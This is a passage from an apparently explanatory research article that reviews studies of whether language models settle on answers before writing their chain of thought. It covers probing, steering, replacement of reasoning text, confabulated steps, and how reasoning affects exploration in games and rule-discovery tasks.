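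Two details suggest that the reasoning did matter. Without reasoning, the same steering changed only 18 to 29 per cent of Qwen's decisions. If the reasoning followed a finished decision, we would expect similar rates in both modes, although a longer reply is also steered more times. In all eight comparisons, the decisions that steering changed also had longer reasoning before steering than those it didn't change. On When2Call, for example, Qwen's original reasoning averaged 420 tokens in the cases where steering later caused a tool call, and 158 in the cases where it didn't. Steering may mostly have changed decisions that were already uncertain.

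### Predictable answers that can still change

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested the idea on five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models, which are not trained specifically to reason at length. The models answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sentence about a footballer is plausible. The probe used the state at the colon after "Let's think step by step", and the researchers scored it on 500 questions they hadn't used to build it. The table shows the results for Gemma 2 9B.

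| Task | AUC before reasoning | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.999 | 87.4% | 87.8% |
| Judging social behaviour | 0.996 | 89.8% | 88.6% |
| Plausibility of sports sentences | 0.956 | 77.8% | 89.0% |
| Logical deduction | 0.878 | 65.4% | 89.6% |

The answer was least predictable on tasks where reasoning helped most. The other four models had an AUC of only 0.69 to 0.78 on logical deduction, so they seem to work out much of the answer to those questions while writing. The puzzles that Han and colleagues used fit this pattern.

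But an answer can be highly predictable before it is fixed. A teacher can predict that a good student will answer 391 when asked for 17 times 23, but the student still has to do the multiplication. A probe could likewise succeed by detecting something about the question that reliably leads to a certain answer. In the tool experiments, that could be whether the prompt lists a suitable tool.

We can test whether the answer is already fixed by changing the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes. Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis on 50 correctly answered questions for each of 20 combinations of model and task. In 18 of the combinations, no more than 20 per cent of answers changed, which is good evidence that the models often didn't need the text. The clearest exception was Gemma 2 9B on the sports sentences, where 52 per cent of answers changed, even though the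 probe had predicted the answers with an AUC of 0.956.

They also replaced the reasoning with a version containing a mistake that pointed to the opposite answer. On anachronisms, this changed more than half of the answers in every model, even though the probe had predicted these answers almost perfectly, with an AUC of at least 0.988. The written reasoning could therefore change an answer even when the model leaned strongly toward it before writing anything.

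The steering results are harder to assess. An abstract of the same work under a different title, *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, reports that steering along the probe's direction changed the answer in over 50 per cent of cases. But there were only two possible answers, so steering that reduced the model to guessing would also change the answer about half the time, and random directions approached that rate at high strengths. The probe's direction always outperformed random ones, most clearly in the two largest models. As in the tool experiments, steering continued through the reasoning and the final answer, and Cox and colleagues acknowledge that it may have acted partly on the answer token itself.

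Some steered models stated correct facts and then drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them. In those cases the answer can't have come from the written argument. In the one reasoning model Cox and colleagues tested, the probe had some success but steering rarely changed the answer. They suggest the probes mostly detect general concepts such as "implausible" rather than a stored answer. The model can use such a concept as evidence in its reasoning, but other evidence might outweigh it.

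### Text that continues after the answer

A model could also start undecided, settle on an answer halfway through its reasoning and keep writing. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on seven reasoning benchmarks in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*. At each reasoning step, they used the logit lens to check whether the model gave the correct answer a probability above 0.3, and searched the text so far for that answer. The two checks agreed on 61.9 per cent of steps on average, ranging from 4 per cent for Qwen2.5-32B on a planning benchmark to over 90 per cent for other models on other tasks.

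In 58 per cent of about 168,000 recorded mismatches, the text continued but the probability hardly moved. Li and colleagues call these "confabulated steps" and conclude that the model has usually settled on its answer by then. They also report that the answer never changed during such steps, but this follows almost directly from how they selected them. Better evidence comes from replacing the text of these steps with other text, which lowered accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points ($p = 0.78$).

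The measure tracks the correct answer rather than the model's final answer, so it can't show when a model settles on a wrong answer. Li and colleagues checked the logit lens against a tuned lens, which agreed with it on at least 99 per cent of steps, and Patchscopes, which agreed on about 75 per cent.

Agreement between text and lens tended to be lower where written reasoning improved the results more. Li and colleagues followed the answer from step to step, while Cox and colleagues, whose finding looks like the opposite, predicted it before any reasoning. A model can need the first half of its reasoning to find an answer and then write a second half that adds nothing.

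### Making use of evidence and looking for it

Even if written reasoning can change a choice, it may not fix the weakness the Llama models showed in the alchemy game. Playing well requires learning from past attempts and choosing elements that open up new possibilities. Recent comparisons suggest that reasoning helps more with learning from evidence than with deciding what to try next.

*Active probabilistic reasoning in humans and LLMs* separately measures how well a player draws conclusions from evidence and how well it chooses which evidence to collect. Reasoning greatly improved the conclusions but only modestly improved the choice of evidence. Harris and Slivkins (2026), in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, made a similar split using bandit tasks. They found reasoning models most promising for exploitation, which means choosing the best option given what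 is already known, though still too slow or expensive for many uses.

In *Failing to Falsify* (2026), models had to discover a hidden rule by testing examples. They risked confirmation bias, which here means testing only examples that fit their current guess. Turning on thinking mode in three Qwen3 models, with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, mostly raised the share of rules they found, but it did not make them more likely to test examples that might prove their guess wrong. The study's interventions against the bias changed how the thinking models explored, but not how the non-thinking ones did. Room to write may therefore make a model more responsive to advice on how to explore without making it explore better unprompted.

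The biochemistry experiments fit this pattern. Akke and colleagues compared what the reasoning models wrote about exploring with what their choices achieved. The models acted on their stated intentions, but a stronger intention to explore wasn't associated with gaining more information. The relationship became positive only when the models had a statistical tool that estimated the uncertainty of each prediction. Writing "explore" makes the intention available to the early layers at the next token, but it doesn't provide an estimate of which experiment would be most informative.

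The same limit applies to the alchemy game. If a model writes that it should look for promising elements, every later layer can use that sentence, but the sentence doesn't identify them. To give the late signal at layer 72 a second chance, the model would have to write something like "city probably combines with a lot of things". The higher scores of o1 and DeepSeek-R1 could come partly from such sentences, and o1 did give empowerment more weight than people do. The scores could also come from writing down which pairs have failed, which a player can do without any idea of what an element leads to.
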